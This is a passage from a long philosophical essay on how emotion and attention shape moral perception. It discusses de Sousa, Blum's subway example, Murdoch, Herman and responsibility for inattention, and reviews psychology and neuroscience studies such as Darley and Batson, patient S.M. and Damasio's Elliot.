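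Barrett argues that people construct an emotion by applying emotion concepts to sensations from the body and the world. Text is full of such concepts, but a learner that has only text does not get a sensation such as a racing heart by reading about it.

### Which likeness counts

Whether Nora began with anger or with mere distress, something must connect the horse with the staircase. In both cases somebody took something of hers. But the meeting also resembles the time a younger cousin copied her drawing, which flattered her, and the many times her father told her to share. Every situation resembles many others in some respect, so de Sousa needs to explain why Nora responds to one resemblance rather than another. If she does so because she sees both events as slights, she must already have recognised the slight, which the scenario was supposed to help her do. This is close to Ransom's objection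 that emotions arise too late to help people recognise what context they are in.

De Sousa can reply that people, like the smoke alarm, can respond without judging first. Years of correction have made Nora sensitive to certain combinations of features, such as someone gaining at her expense and seeming to know it. When enough of these features are present, she gets angry. The monkey evidence suggests that some of this sensitivity can be there from the start. This outline of an answer is reasonable, but it leaves out which features count and how much, so we can't use it to predict whether Nora will be angry or flattered. De Sousa told Price that the idea of paradigm scenarios "was, and remains, underdeveloped", and that much is still unknown about how the brain treats situations as similar.

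Another difficulty, shown in *Othello*, is that the facts may fit several scenarios and someone else may choose between them. If a friend whispers "He's always doing that" during the meeting, Nora may get angry before she thinks of any other explanation.

### When the scenario itself is wrong

De Sousa's encyclopedia entry raises a problem for his own theory. If a scenario sets the standard for an emotion, the emotion is appropriate to that scenario by definition. He can still explain ordinary mistakes, in which a situation brings to mind a scenario that does not fit it. Nora's colleague may have meant to mention her but lost track when the client interrupted, in which case her anger is misplaced. In the same way, an adult may get over a childhood fear of clowns by seeing that clowns are harmless.

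Riquelme and Munita mention children who learn their emotions amid domestic violence, and who may cope well at home but misread people in safer places. It is harder to explain what is wrong when a scenario fits the new situation perfectly. For example, a boy might grow up with a father who flies into a rage whenever anyone contradicts him, in a family that treats this as normal. When the boy is grown and his own daughter contradicts him, he is furious. The situation is just like the one he learned from, so he has applied his scenario correctly, but his anger is still unjustified.

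De Sousa answers that people can test a scenario against their other scenarios. In his 1979 article he recommends a rule: "Let your emotions be appropriate to the widest possible range of available scenarios." He modelled it on the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle that people should do what seems best in light of all their relevant reasons. The father might remember how he felt as a boy when a teacher shouted at him for asking a question, and he might have read a novel in which a child stops talking at meals. If he looks at his daughter with these in mind, she may now seem curious or frightened rather than insolent, and his anger may turn into shame. De Sousa calls this "re-gestalting" a situation, after the German word for a shape or pattern.

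No single emotion is decisive in this process. De Sousa compares it to reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together. He thinks any emotional response may be relevant, as may any argument about whether it is justified. But he accepts that beliefs can be coherent without being true, and he says much the same of emotions. If the father's teachers, friends and favourite books had all treated being contradicted as an insult, his emotions would fit together well and still be wrong.

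He also has to feel, or at least notice, that something does not fit. During an argument, his anger directs his attention to his daughter's tone of voice, and he may not see that she is close to tears.

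## The passenger who does not notice: moral perception and its failures

The father misses his daughter's tears because his anger holds his attention elsewhere. People also miss such things when they are calm and mean well. The philosopher Lawrence Blum describes such a case in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994, first published in 1991). John and Joan are sitting in a subway carriage with no empty seats. One of the people standing is a woman in her thirties with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of her much as he is of the other passengers, but Joan sees that she is uncomfortable.

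Blum thinks moral philosophers have given this difference too little attention because they have concentrated on principles and choices. Someone may hold sound principles and deliberate well, but neither will help if she does not perceive that the situation calls for them.

### What John gets wrong

Comparing John with other passengers who keep their seats makes his fault clearer. One thinks that nobody owes a stranger a seat, so his principles are at fault. Another sees that the woman is uncomfortable but reasons badly, concluding that she must be getting off soon because she is near the door. A third knows he should stand up but can't be bothered. John has none of these faults. He hasn't noticed that the woman is struggling, so he has nothing to reason about or decide. If Joan whispered "She's struggling with those bags", he would get up at once, probably a little embarrassed.

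Blum thinks that if John is often like this, he has a defect of character, though not a very serious one. A single lapse would not show such a defect, since anyone can miss something on a bad day.

Another of Blum's cases illustrates Hutton's point that a person can notice the facts without seeing the wrong. Tim, who is white, is waiting for a taxi near a black woman and her child. A taxi drives past them and stops for him, and he gets in, feeling relieved. He saw the taxi pass them, but only later does it strike him that the driver may have done so because of their race.

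In *Attentional Moral Perception*, Vance and Werner (2022) argue that attention to the relevant facts can explain most of what is special about people like Joan. They claim only that people's attention tends to go to features that make a moral difference, and that changing what people attend to can change what they decide. They do not think Joan has to see wrongness or injustice as she sees colour.

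The best evidence they cite for the second claim is an experiment by Teoh and colleagues, in which people accepted or rejected ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. When participants had only 1.5 seconds, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payment or at the partner's. Generous people might look at the partner's payment first, so in some trials the experimenters chose at random which payment participants had to look at first. The payment they were assigned also affected their generosity. When participants had ten seconds, where they looked first made no difference.

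Other evidence is weaker. Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for about a twentieth of a second and found that people identified moral words, such as "justice" and "victim", more often than other words. But Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reported in 2015 that words about clothing had the same advantage. The moral words in such a list are related in meaning, so reading one probably makes the next easier to recognise, which may explain the result without any effect of morality.

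The experiment with money shows that attention affects moral choices, which is enough to take John's failure seriously. But even this experiment does not show that emotion directs attention, so it does not explain why Joan looked where she did.

### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Blum took much of his inspiration from the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but common, noisy and lacking in dignity. M behaves so well that nobody could guess her opinion. To rule out any change in behaviour, Murdoch suggests D may since have emigrated or died.

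M then reflects that she may be snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. D gradually comes to seem spontaneous rather than undignified, and cheerful rather than noisy. Only the way M attends to D has changed. D herself has not changed, and M treats her as she did before.

Murdoch uses "attention" to mean a just and loving way of looking at an individual, an idea she took from Simone Weil. It requires more than looking for longer. John could correct his mistake in a second by looking up, but M has been looking at D all along, and her jealousy has distorted what she sees.

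Murdoch invented the example, so she can stipulate that M's second view of D is truer than her first. A real M would need some way to check, because a woman who wants peace in the family might talk herself into liking her daughter-in-law. She might ask people with nothing at stake what they think of D, or notice whether her new opinion helps her predict what D will do. The case still shows that a person can improve morally without making any new choice that others could observe, which is hard to explain if morality is only about choosing well.

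Feeling both hinders and helps M in Murdoch's example, since jealousy hides D's good qualities and love helps to reveal them. But the example does not show that love was necessary, because a fair-minded M who never grew fond of D might also have revised her opinion.

### Compassion as a kind of perception

Several philosophers think emotions are themselves a way of perceiving value. Sabine Döring gives the example of someone who feels indignant at the harsh punishment of a toddler. The punishment seems unjust to her, much as there seems to be a cat on the mat to someone looking at it. Tappolet and Robert Roberts defend similar views.

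They point to several features that emotions share with perception. Both present the world as a certain way, so both can be mistaken. Neither is under direct voluntary control, and either can persist when a person knows better, as when someone fears a dog they know is harmless. Neither seems to require inference. And a person can usually take either at face value unless something suggests that it is misleading.

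Roberts compares having an emotion to seeing an ambiguous drawing as a duck or as a rabbit. He calls an emotion a "concern-based construal", because how a person construes a situation depends on what she cares about. On his account, Joan's compassion is a way of seeing the woman as suffering and in need of relief. Joan sees her this way because she already cares how other people are doing.

This could explain how discomfort comes to strike Joan as a reason. John might report afterwards that the woman kept shifting her grip, just as he might report that her coat was green. Through compassion, Joan sees the shifting grip as a reason to offer a seat, without having to ask what it has to do with her. But as with the neighbour's unease at the silence, something other than compassion must have registered the discomfort first.

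Michael Brady, in *Emotional Insight* (2013), argues that emotions do not justify beliefs the way perceptions do. If someone asks Joan why she thinks the woman's coat is green, she can say that she sees it. If someone asks why she thinks the woman needs a seat, "I feel sorry for her" is a poor answer, and she should mention the bags instead. It also makes sense to ask Joan why she feels sorry, but not to ask for her reasons for seeing green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point against the theory that emotions are merely feelings: people can justify their anger by citing someone's disparaging tone, but nobody can justify the taste of chocolate. Brady concludes that the bags justify Joan's belief, and that her compassion at most stands in for such reasons until she finds them.

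Brady's second objection draws on his view of what emotions are for. He thinks they capture and hold attention, as on Hutton's account, so that people will look for reasons that bear on their first reaction. If a pang of compassion had already justified Joan's belief, she would have much less need to look at the bags. By contrast, people who see that a coat is green do not usually go on to study it.

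Defenders of the perceptual theory can reply that people also look twice at a coat in bad light, and that the first look still gave them some evidence. Compassion might likewise justify Joan's belief a little, unless she discovers that the bags are full of balloons. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say what is wrong. If her unease has usually been right, it would be strange to ignore it until she works out the reason. Brady could answer that her record rather than her unease then justifies her belief. That seems partly right, but people trust their eyesight without first checking its record, and it isn't obvious why emotions should always meet a higher standard.

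The dispute matters more for knowledge than for salience. Even if compassion never justifies a belief, it might keep Joan looking until she finds something that does. Brady's account therefore weakens the epistemic claim about emotion but supports the causal one.

The causal claim needs qualifying too. Mitchell, in *Emotion and Attention*, points out that Brady's description fits fear much better than some other emotions. Disgust makes people turn away from its object, boredom lets their attention drift, and happiness tends to broaden their attention. Seeing someone suffer can also produce an emotion that makes people turn away. A passenger who finds it painful to watch the woman struggle may open a newspaper and then notice less than someone who felt nothing.

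### Whether emotions represent values at all

Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones, in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, raise a more basic doubt about what we gain by saying that an emotion represents its object as good, bad or dangerous. Their example is bacteria that contain tiny magnetic structures. These structures line up with the Earth's magnetic field, which makes the bacteria swim downwards, towards the oxygen-poor water they need. A mechanical account already explains why the bacteria swim that way, so saying that the structures represent north, oxygen-poor water or safety adds nothing to the explanation.

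According to Schroeter and colleagues, anyone who thinks that emotions represent values has to show how emotions differ from the bacteria case. Joan perceives the woman's strained posture, and she tends to pay attention to such things and to help. Her compassion represents the strain as bad only if representing it that way explains something that her perceptions and tendencies do not.

One possible answer is that it explains how compassion can be mistaken. Suppose the woman is training for a weightlifting competition and enjoys carrying heavy bags. Joan sees the bags correctly, but her compassion is misplaced. A sceptic can reply that her compassion is merely inappropriate, as a handshake can be inappropriate without being false.

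Another answer appeals to flexibility. The bacteria only swim, whereas compassion might lead Joan to offer her seat, hold a bag or ask someone nearer to stand up. These actions have little in common except that they respond to something bad about the woman's situation. This answer is better, but perhaps Joan simply wants the woman to be more comfortable. That desire would explain the same actions without any representation of value.

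Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni propose a compromise. When a person believes that it is raining, she takes it to be true that it is raining, but truth is not part of the content of her belief. Similarly, they argue, to fear a dog is to take it as dangerous, but "this dog is dangerous" is not the content of the fear. Compassion would then be a way of taking someone's suffering as bad. This view keeps the connection between emotion and value but gives up the close analogy between having an emotion and seeing that something is green.

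None of these views has clearly won. Someone can claim that compassion affects what Joan notices without answering the sceptics, but has to answer them to claim that emotions justify moral beliefs in the way that vision justifies beliefs about colour.

### Learned rules in place of feelings

On the account of Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, moral features can stand out without the help of feelings. Kant's test for an action asks whether a person could will that everyone act on the same "maxim", which is roughly the intention and the reason behind it. But the person has to formulate the maxim before testing it. "I will stay seated because I am tired" sounds innocent, while "I will stay seated although someone nearby needs the seat more" calls for a closer look. If John never notices the woman, he will test the wrong maxim and get a reassuring result.

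In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985), Herman argues that people need "rules of moral salience", which they learn as children and which shape how they perceive situations. The rules pick out features that require moral attention, such as that an action would deceive someone or cause pain, but do not determine what to do. A person who has learned that deception is morally serious will notice that her plan for a surprise party involves lying to her sister, but may still decide that the lie is harmless.

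An earlier example of Herman's shows why she does not trust feeling to pick out what matters morally. Late at night, a man is struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum. A person who acts from sympathy alone will want to help him carry it. Sympathy responds to his struggle, just as Joan's compassion responds to the shopping bags, and would do so even if he were stealing a painting. Someone with the right rules would notice that it is late and that he is at the museum's back door.

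A defender of the emotions can say that a decent person would feel suspicious as well as sympathetic. She probably would, but only because she has learned what a theft looks like. So de Sousa and Herman agree about how much depends on upbringing, but differ over whether upbringing works by attaching feelings to situations or by teaching people what to look for.

Herman's view also has difficulties. John would accept the rule that people's discomfort deserves attention, but he would still have to recognise discomfort in the way one woman stands and grips her bags. No list of rules could describe every way it might show. Blum's essay is partly about this gap between rules and particular situations. Herman could reply that her rules are more like trained habits of noticing than like sentences, and this seems to be what she means. But then calling them rules does little to explain how they work,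 and some of the habits could be emotional.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says people should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons and places where the poor live, because going there helps to cultivate sympathy. He thought sympathy could move people to act when the thought of duty alone might not. On this view, feeling is a useful aid, but a person with no sympathy could still know what to look for.

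If Herman is right, a system without emotion could find the right features salient, provided its training had given it the right rules. Training a language model on what people choose to mention is a rough substitute for the upbringing she describes, though only experiments can show how well it works.

But people also revise the rules they grew up with, which for Herman takes more than good habits. She bases the rules on respect for persons as ends in themselves. Someone brought up to think that servants' feelings do not count can come to see that the rule is wrong, because it conflicts with that respect. A system that had learned only which features people usually treat as important would reproduce the rule about servants along with the others. To correct it, the system would need some grasp of what the rules are for, though that might not require emotion.

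### Whether John is to blame

Suppose Joan gives up her seat and afterwards asks John how he could just sit there. He answers that he didn't notice. That may excuse him, or his failure to notice may be what she is complaining about.

Many philosophers think that people are to blame only for what they control. John did not choose to overlook the woman's discomfort, and he could hardly have chosen to notice it, since he would have had to be thinking of it already. On the strictest versions of this view, John is to blame only if his ignorance results from an earlier choice, such as shutting his eyes as he sat down so that nobody could ask him to move. In 1983, Holly Smith called such a choice a "benighting act". Most inattentive passengers have made no such choice. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman accept the consequence that people are to blame for what they do unwittingly much less often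 than we tend to think.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a milder view of negligence, that it could be fair to hold people responsible if they had the normal capacity to take care and a fair opportunity to use it. John has good eyesight and can recognise discomfort, so he could be responsible on Hart's view. Critics object that a capacity is not much use when nothing prompts a person to use it.

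In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), Angela Smith rejects the view that responsibility requires control. She begins with the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but people apologise because forgetting seems to reflect how much the friend matters to them. Smith argues that what people notice also depends on what they care about. It makes sense to ask John to reconsider how much other passengers matter to him, but not to reconsider being short-sighted. Archer holds a closely related view, that salience reflects a person's outlook on what matters.

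A case from George Sher challenges Smith's view. On a hot day, Alessandra leaves the family dog in the car while she collects her children from school. A quarrel inside takes longer than she expected, and she forgets the dog, which has collapsed from the heat by the time she returns. Sher thinks she is to blame, but she may love the dog as much as anyone could, so it is hard to see her lapse as a sign that she did not care.

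Smith need only claim that people *tend* to notice what they care about. If they do, a single lapse is weak evidence of indifference, while a long series is much stronger evidence. This fits Blum's view that John's problem is what he characteristically misses. It also suggests that Joan should not conclude much about John from one journey.

Some people also fail to notice because they would lose something by noticing. Vance and Werner describe an experiment in which participants had to say which half of a screen contained more dots. On some trials they earned more by choosing a particular side, whether or not it was correct, and on these trials they looked less at the dots that would have shown them the right answer. Passengers have a similar incentive, since anyone who sees that the woman is struggling may have to stand. If John keeps his eyes on his phone partly for this reason, his failure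 is less innocent than he thinks, and even philosophers who hold that blame requires control have something to blame him for.

### Students in a hurry

If noticing reflects what people care about, it should not depend much on whether they are running late. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, staged an emergency that bears on this. They took the idea from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass a man robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan stops to help.

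Their participants were students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either on the parable or on the jobs that suit seminary graduates, and then walked to another building to record it. An assistant told some that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

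Darley and Batson analysed the results of 40 students, 16 of whom offered some kind of help. The rate was 63 per cent among those with time to spare, 45 per cent among those told to go straight over and 10 per cent among those who were late. Some students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would help.

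The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference to whether students helped, but with so few students, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Fifty-three per cent of the students who were going to discuss the parable helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975 that the data favoured an effect of the parable over no effect. Hurry had a much clearer effect, and Wills and Van Bavel, who made a teaching video about the experiment, note that this effect did not depend significantly on the topic of the talk.

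The helping rates do not show how many of the hurried students resembled John, because a student who never realised that the man might need help counts as not helping, and so does one who realised it and walked on. Lyons-Padilla, summarising the experiment for a Stanford website, writes that hurry might force people to choose between helping and another goal, and that it might also narrow their attention so that they take in fewer details.

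Darley and Batson tried to distinguish students who failed to notice that the man might be in need, whom their scale scored 0, from students who noticed but did nothing, whom it scored 1. Ten judges ranked the scale's categories by how much help each showed. Nine put noticing and doing nothing above not noticing, and one put it below. To tell the two groups apart, the researchers sometimes had to rely on a questionnaire that students filled in after recording their talks, which asked when they had last seen someone who seemed to need help.

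A student's answer to that question is poor evidence of what he noticed in the alley. In interviews afterwards, all the students said that, on reflection, the man might have needed help, but many did not seem to have realized this as they passed him. The question may have led some of them to reinterpret what they remembered. Others arrived at the second building looking upset, which suggests they had noticed the man's possible need and felt torn between helping him and keeping the experimenter waiting.

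In 1978, Batson and colleagues returned to the problem with students who either did or did not believe that an experimenter badly needed their data. Being in a hurry made students much less likely to help if they thought their data were essential, but had much less effect on the others. If hurry worked only by narrowing attention, it should have affected both groups about equally, unless the students who thought their data were essential were also more preoccupied. Conflicting obligations therefore probably explain much of the effect. This weakens the earlier experiment as evidence about moral perception, although some students may still have failed to notice the person who needed help.

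A more recent experiment is closer to Blum's carriage example. In *Unexpected events and prosocial behavior* (2025), Pagnini, Grosso and colleagues sent a woman wearing a false pregnant belly onto full trains on the Milan metro. Somebody offered her a seat on 38 per cent of 77 rides. On another 61 rides, a man dressed as Batman boarded by a different door, and somebody offered her a seat on 67 per cent of them.

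The researchers suggest that Batman broke people's routine and made them more aware of their surroundings. If so, many passengers on the ordinary rides were like John, in that their principles were sound enough but nothing made them look up. But Pagnini and colleagues admit that a superhero may also have made people think of helping. By making everyone look around, Batman may also have made it harder for passengers to pretend that they had not seen the woman. None of the helpers they interviewed gave him as a reason, and 14 of 32 said that they had not seen him, so perhaps some of them reacted to other passengers' reactions. The researchers interviewed only people who gave up their seats, so nobody asked those who stayed seated whether they had noticed her.

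## Patient S.M.: how the brain detects relevance

Researchers have measured precisely what a woman known as S.M. does not look at. S.M. has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that destroyed both her amygdalae, small almond-shaped structures deep in the brain. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, she could not recognise fear in photographs of faces or draw a frightened face, although she could recognise and draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones. Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues note in *Fear and the Human Amygdala* that she could still tell one person's face from another's.

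In 2005, the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs and his colleagues found that S.M. had trouble recognising fear because she rarely looked at people's eyes, whatever their expression. This affected her recognition of fear most because the eyes are the most important feature for identifying it. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as other people did, even without a working amygdala.

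S.M. resembles John, who would have given up his seat if Joan had whispered to him. But Joan's whisper would have told John what was wrong, while the researchers told S.M. only where to look. She then recognized the fear in the face herself, so her ability to interpret fear was intact. Without the instruction, she didn't look where she needed to.

### Where S.M. looks first

In *Impaired fixation to eyes following amygdala damage arises from abnormal bottom-up attention*, Kennedy and Adolphs (2010) investigated why S.M. looks less at people's eyes. They recorded her eye movements and those of five other women of about her age as they looked at photographs of smiling faces. The other women looked first at the eyes 74 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for S.M. The eye region took up 22 per cent of the face, so she looked there first less often than she would have by chance. The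 difference between her and the other women was smaller on later glances at the same face.

The researchers then hid each face except for a small patch wherever the viewer was looking. Without being told to, S.M. now looked first at the eyes 60 per cent of the time, the same as the other women.

So S.M. does not seem to dislike looking at eyes, and she knows that they are worth finding. Psychologists distinguish top-down attention, which follows a person's aims and knowledge, from bottom-up attention, which is drawn by something in the scene. Kennedy and Adolphs conclude that only S.M.'s bottom-up attention is impaired. When she can see a whole face, the eyes do not draw her attention as they draw other people's. When she can see almost nothing, nothing else draws her attention either, and she relies on what she knows. It is unclear how she learned that eyes matter, since she lost her amygdalae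 early in life.

One patient and five comparison subjects are weak evidence, but some other studies support the finding. *Amygdala lesions in rhesus macaques decrease attention to threat* reports that monkeys with damaged amygdalae still look at eyes more than at other features, but that this preference is much weaker than in healthy monkeys. In a brain-imaging study that Kennedy and Adolphs describe, the amygdala was active when healthy people looked at the mouth of a fearful face and then at its eyes, which suggests that it helps direct gaze. Men with psychopathic traits also look less at the eyes of emotional faces, according to *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes*, though perhaps for other reasons.

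Adolphs connects S.M.'s case with the problem that defeated Dennett's robots. In an article on BioEd Online, he says that people would be overwhelmed if they took in everything around them, so they need some way "to decide what's important".

### Scherer's appraisal checks

The psychologist Klaus Scherer has a detailed theory of how people do this, the component process model, which Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2005) describe. On this theory, an emotion develops as a person evaluates an event through a series of checks. Suppose Ines is reading in a café when a man at the next table slaps his small son. Her checks would go roughly as follows:

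1. **Relevance.** Ines registers whether the event is new, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant in itself, and whether it bears on her goals and needs. The slap is sudden, the boy's cry is unpleasant whatever caused it, and she cares about children. She looks up from her book.
2. **Implications.** She evaluates who caused the event and why, what is likely to happen next, and whether it helps or hinders what she wants. The man hit the boy on purpose, and he has raised his hand again.
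3. **Coping.** She evaluates what she can do. She could speak to the man or fetch the manager.
4. **Norms.** She compares the event with her own standards and with those of other people. She thinks nobody should hit a child.

The results of the checks shape Ines's emotion. If she thinks she can stop the man, she will probably be angry, but if he is drunk and twice her size, she may be more frightened than angry. If she sees that he was swatting a wasp, she may feel only relief.

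Ines judges the slap wrong only at the end of this sequence. She looks up because of a noise, a cry and her concern for children. In Hutton's terms, she notices morally relevant properties before she perceives a moral one. This suggests that people are more likely to miss a quiet wrong. If the man had calmly told his son that he was worthless, there would have been no sudden noise, and Ines would have had to understand the words before she could find them unpleasant.

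Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Comment*, describe appraisal as a cycle that starts with a rough evaluation and refines it on each pass, so later checks can change the results of earlier ones. Based on a few early findings, they also suggest that people may compare an event with their own values automatically but need more deliberate control to comply with social norms.

*Unpacking the cognitive architecture of emotion processes* (Grandjean and Scherer, 2008) tested the order of the checks in two studies using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The brain responded differently to new and familiar stimuli about 95 milliseconds after they appeared. It distinguished stimuli relevant to the task from others at about 160 milliseconds, and stimuli that helped with a goal from those that hindered it at 400 to 450 milliseconds. The healthy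 women in Kennedy and Adolphs's study took about 250 milliseconds to make their first glance at a whole face, so the first two responses come early enough to influence where a person looks.

The times fit Scherer's order, but they are weaker evidence for separate checks. A difference at 160 milliseconds shows that the brain has told two kinds of stimulus apart by then, and it could have done so in many ways. Van Peer, Grandjean and Scherer (2014), in *Sequential unfolding of appraisals*, found that the brain seemed to evaluate novelty first, then novelty and pleasantness together. None of these times is for the comparison with norms, the check that matters most for moral salience.

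### Whether the amygdala detects relevance

Researchers used to think the amygdala mainly detected threats. In *The Human Amygdala*, Sander, Grafman and Zalla (2003) proposed that it detects relevant events in general, of which threats are only one kind. They define an event as relevant to someone if it significantly affects that person's goals, needs or well-being, for better or worse. Zalla and Sperduti (2013) repeat this definition.

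Brosch and Sander review evidence for this proposal. Pictures of food activate the amygdala more when people are hungry. In another study, people evaluated names such as "Hitler" and "Mother Teresa", and the names of both good and bad people activated the amygdala. When they evaluated only how positive each name was, the names of bad people did not activate it. A threat detector should have responded to "Hitler" in both tasks.

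Researchers can describe almost anything that activates the amygdala as relevant after the fact. Murray, Kutlikova and colleagues (2023), in *The Amygdala and Appraised Concern-Relevance*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance what would be relevant. They scanned 35 students picking out target letters and symbols. They told the students that one task predicted academic success, another would determine their pay and a third was for calibrating the scanner. The amygdala responded more strongly to targets in students who were more motivated to study, but only in the task said to predict academic success. The letters meant nothing in themselves, so the difference probably came from what the students thought was at stake. However, the study was small, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

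Scans also cannot show that people need the amygdala to detect relevance. Patients who have lost it provide a better test, and their results are mixed. *Intact rapid detection of fearful faces in the absence of the amygdala* (Tsuchiya, Moradi and colleagues, 2009) found that S.M. detected fearful faces as rapidly as other people, even though she could not say that the same faces were afraid. She also processed them normally even when she was not conscious of them. *Preferential attention to animals and people is independent of the amygdala* (Wang, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2014) found that four patients with amygdala damage still attended preferentially to people and animals.

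*Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions* (Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan, 2015) suggests that fearful faces are the wrong test. A fearful face shows that something is threatening somebody, but an angry face threatens the person looking at it. Twin sisters with Urbach-Wiethe disease and sixteen healthy women searched for an angry face among happy ones, or the reverse, in groups of up to 12. The healthy women found angry faces faster than happy ones, while the twins found happy faces faster.

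The result suggests that the amygdala helps people notice threats quickly, but it fits poorly with the broader proposal. In an earlier experiment, the same twins had noticed emotionally arousing words as readily as other people, so they seem to have lost some sensitivity to threat while keeping a more general sensitivity to relevance. Bach and colleagues say that undamaged parts of the amygdala, or other parts of the brain, may have preserved this general sensitivity. They also warn against generalising from two people, only one of whom showed a clear reversal when they analysed the twins separately.

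Later work on epilepsy patients gives the amygdala a larger part in early processing than Tsuchiya and colleagues did. In most people, fearful faces produce a stronger electrical response than neutral ones after about 170 milliseconds. Framorando, Moses and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid processing of fearful faces relies on the right amygdala*, found this difference in patients whose left amygdala had been surgically removed, but not in those who had lost the right one. S.M. might still detect fearful faces rapidly because her brain has had decades to develop another way to do so.

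The amygdala therefore probably helps detect relevance but isn't the only part of the brain that can. Even defenders of the proposal have moved toward this view. In *Computational analysis, appraised concern-relevance, and the amygdala*, Stussi and Sander (2024) still think the amygdala is a key region, but they expect networks rather than single regions to explain appraisal.

### Whether moral content attracts attention

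None of these experiments required anyone to notice a wrong. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) came closer in *The moral pop-out effect*, which reports the experiments on briefly flashed words that Vance and Werner cite. People had to say whether each string of letters was a word. In all three experiments they recognized moral words more readily than other words, although the moral words were no shorter or more common. According to Bownds (2014), in *Morality and perception speed*, people could recognize a moral word after 40 milliseconds but needed about 50 for other words.

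Firestone and Scholl's result with clothing words suggests that related words of any kind would produce the same advantage. Gantman and Van Bavel have replied that the advantage for moral words appears only when the words are barely visible, and that it remains after they allow for how pleasant, arousing or extreme the words are. The second point shows that moral words do not stand out merely because they are emotional. But neither point rules out the possibility that the advantage comes from the words being related. Clothing words are not very emotional either, and a related word should help most when a word is hard to see. Gantman, Devraj-Kizuk and colleagues (2020) found the advantage again in *The time-course of moral perception*, which shows that it is reliable but does not show what causes it.

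A better test would keep the words the same and change how much morality matters to the reader. Hungry people are more likely to detect words about food, and people who have just read about an unsolved crime might likewise detect moral words more easily. Even that result would show only that people read certain words more easily. Someone who calls an act "cruel" has already recognised that it is cruel, and a person could read the word quickly but still miss the cruelty of a joke.

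### Whether the evaluation must be felt

The evidence from faces and EEG supports a version of the causal claim about emotion. People evaluate events roughly and very early, and this evaluation helps determine where they look. The evidence also provides a partial answer to the regress objection, since the brain can register that something is new or unpleasant without first judging that it deserves attention.

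But this early evaluation may not be a feeling. Grandjean, Sander and Scherer (2008), in *Conscious emotional experience emerges as a function of multilevel, appraisal-driven response synchronization*, argue that people become conscious of an emotion when appraisal has synchronized their bodily and mental responses. If so, Ines starts to look up before she feels anything about the slap, and her feeling may then keep her looking. Whether emotion made her look up depends on whether appraisal is part of an emotion or only its cause, and theorists disagree about that. On either view, a system could in principle carry out such checks without feeling anything, which is one reason to look for appraisal in language models.

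S.M. still has emotions. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes that she shows a normal range of emotion in company, and that about half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further in remarks published by the Martinos Center, saying that people do not need an amygdala to experience or perceive fear. S.M.'s case therefore shows what can happen when a person loses something that guides attention, but it does not show that what she lost was a feeling.

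The instruction to look at the eyes fully made up for the missing guidance, at least in the laboratory. It worked because the researchers already knew which part of a face shows fear, and eyes are in the same place on every face. Nobody could have given John an equally simple instruction for the subway. "Look at the standing passengers' hands" would have helped him with the woman carrying the bags, but not with a man about to faint.

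## Patient Elliot: knowing what matters without being moved by it

S.M. could recognise fear once someone told her where to look. Friends of a man known as Elliot also drew his attention to a danger, warning him that his new business partner was disreputable. He understood them but went ahead with the business anyway and lost all his savings.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio tells Elliot's story in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had a good job and a family when he developed a brain tumour, which grew to the size of a small orange. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. Most of the damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the underside and inner surface of the front of the brain.

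Afterwards Elliot could no longer get through a day's work. When he had a client's documents to sort, he might spend the whole afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance to the case. Or he might start reading one and carry on all day. He lost that job and several others, and two marriages ended in divorce.

Elliot's intelligence was well above average and his memory was excellent. He did well even on tests that usually reveal frontal damage, such as estimating how many giraffes live in New York City. Damasio was slow to notice that Elliot told his own story as if it had happened to somebody else. In many hours of conversation, Elliot never showed sadness or impatience, and Damasio thought the story upset him more than it upset Elliot. After one session looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot remarked that such things had once moved him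 and no longer did, a condition Damasio sums up as "to know but not to feel".

Elliot spent the afternoon comparing ways to file the documents, though any sensible one would have done. Dennett's robot R2D1 had a similar problem, as it was still working through implications when the bomb went off. Damasio suspects that without emotion, Elliot could not give different values to his options, so none stood out.

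Damasio found the same combination of poor decisions and flat emotion in all 12 patients he had studied with similar damage. This doesn't show that the flat emotion caused the poor decisions, because one injury can disrupt two functions that depend on neighboring brain areas. The patients also still had some emotion. Elliot occasionally lost his temper briefly, and *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* lists outbursts, often from frustration, as typical of people injured in this region as adults.

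### What Elliot still knew

Researchers have also written a good deal about a patient called E.V.R., a successful professional until he had the same kind of tumour. He is almost certainly Elliot, so the two names should count as one case. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000), which calls E.V.R. probably the best-documented case of its kind, cites *Descartes' Error* as one of its sources on him. It also cites Saver and Damasio (1991), *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*, and Damasio's book describes Jeffrey Saver testing Elliot on exactly this knowledge.

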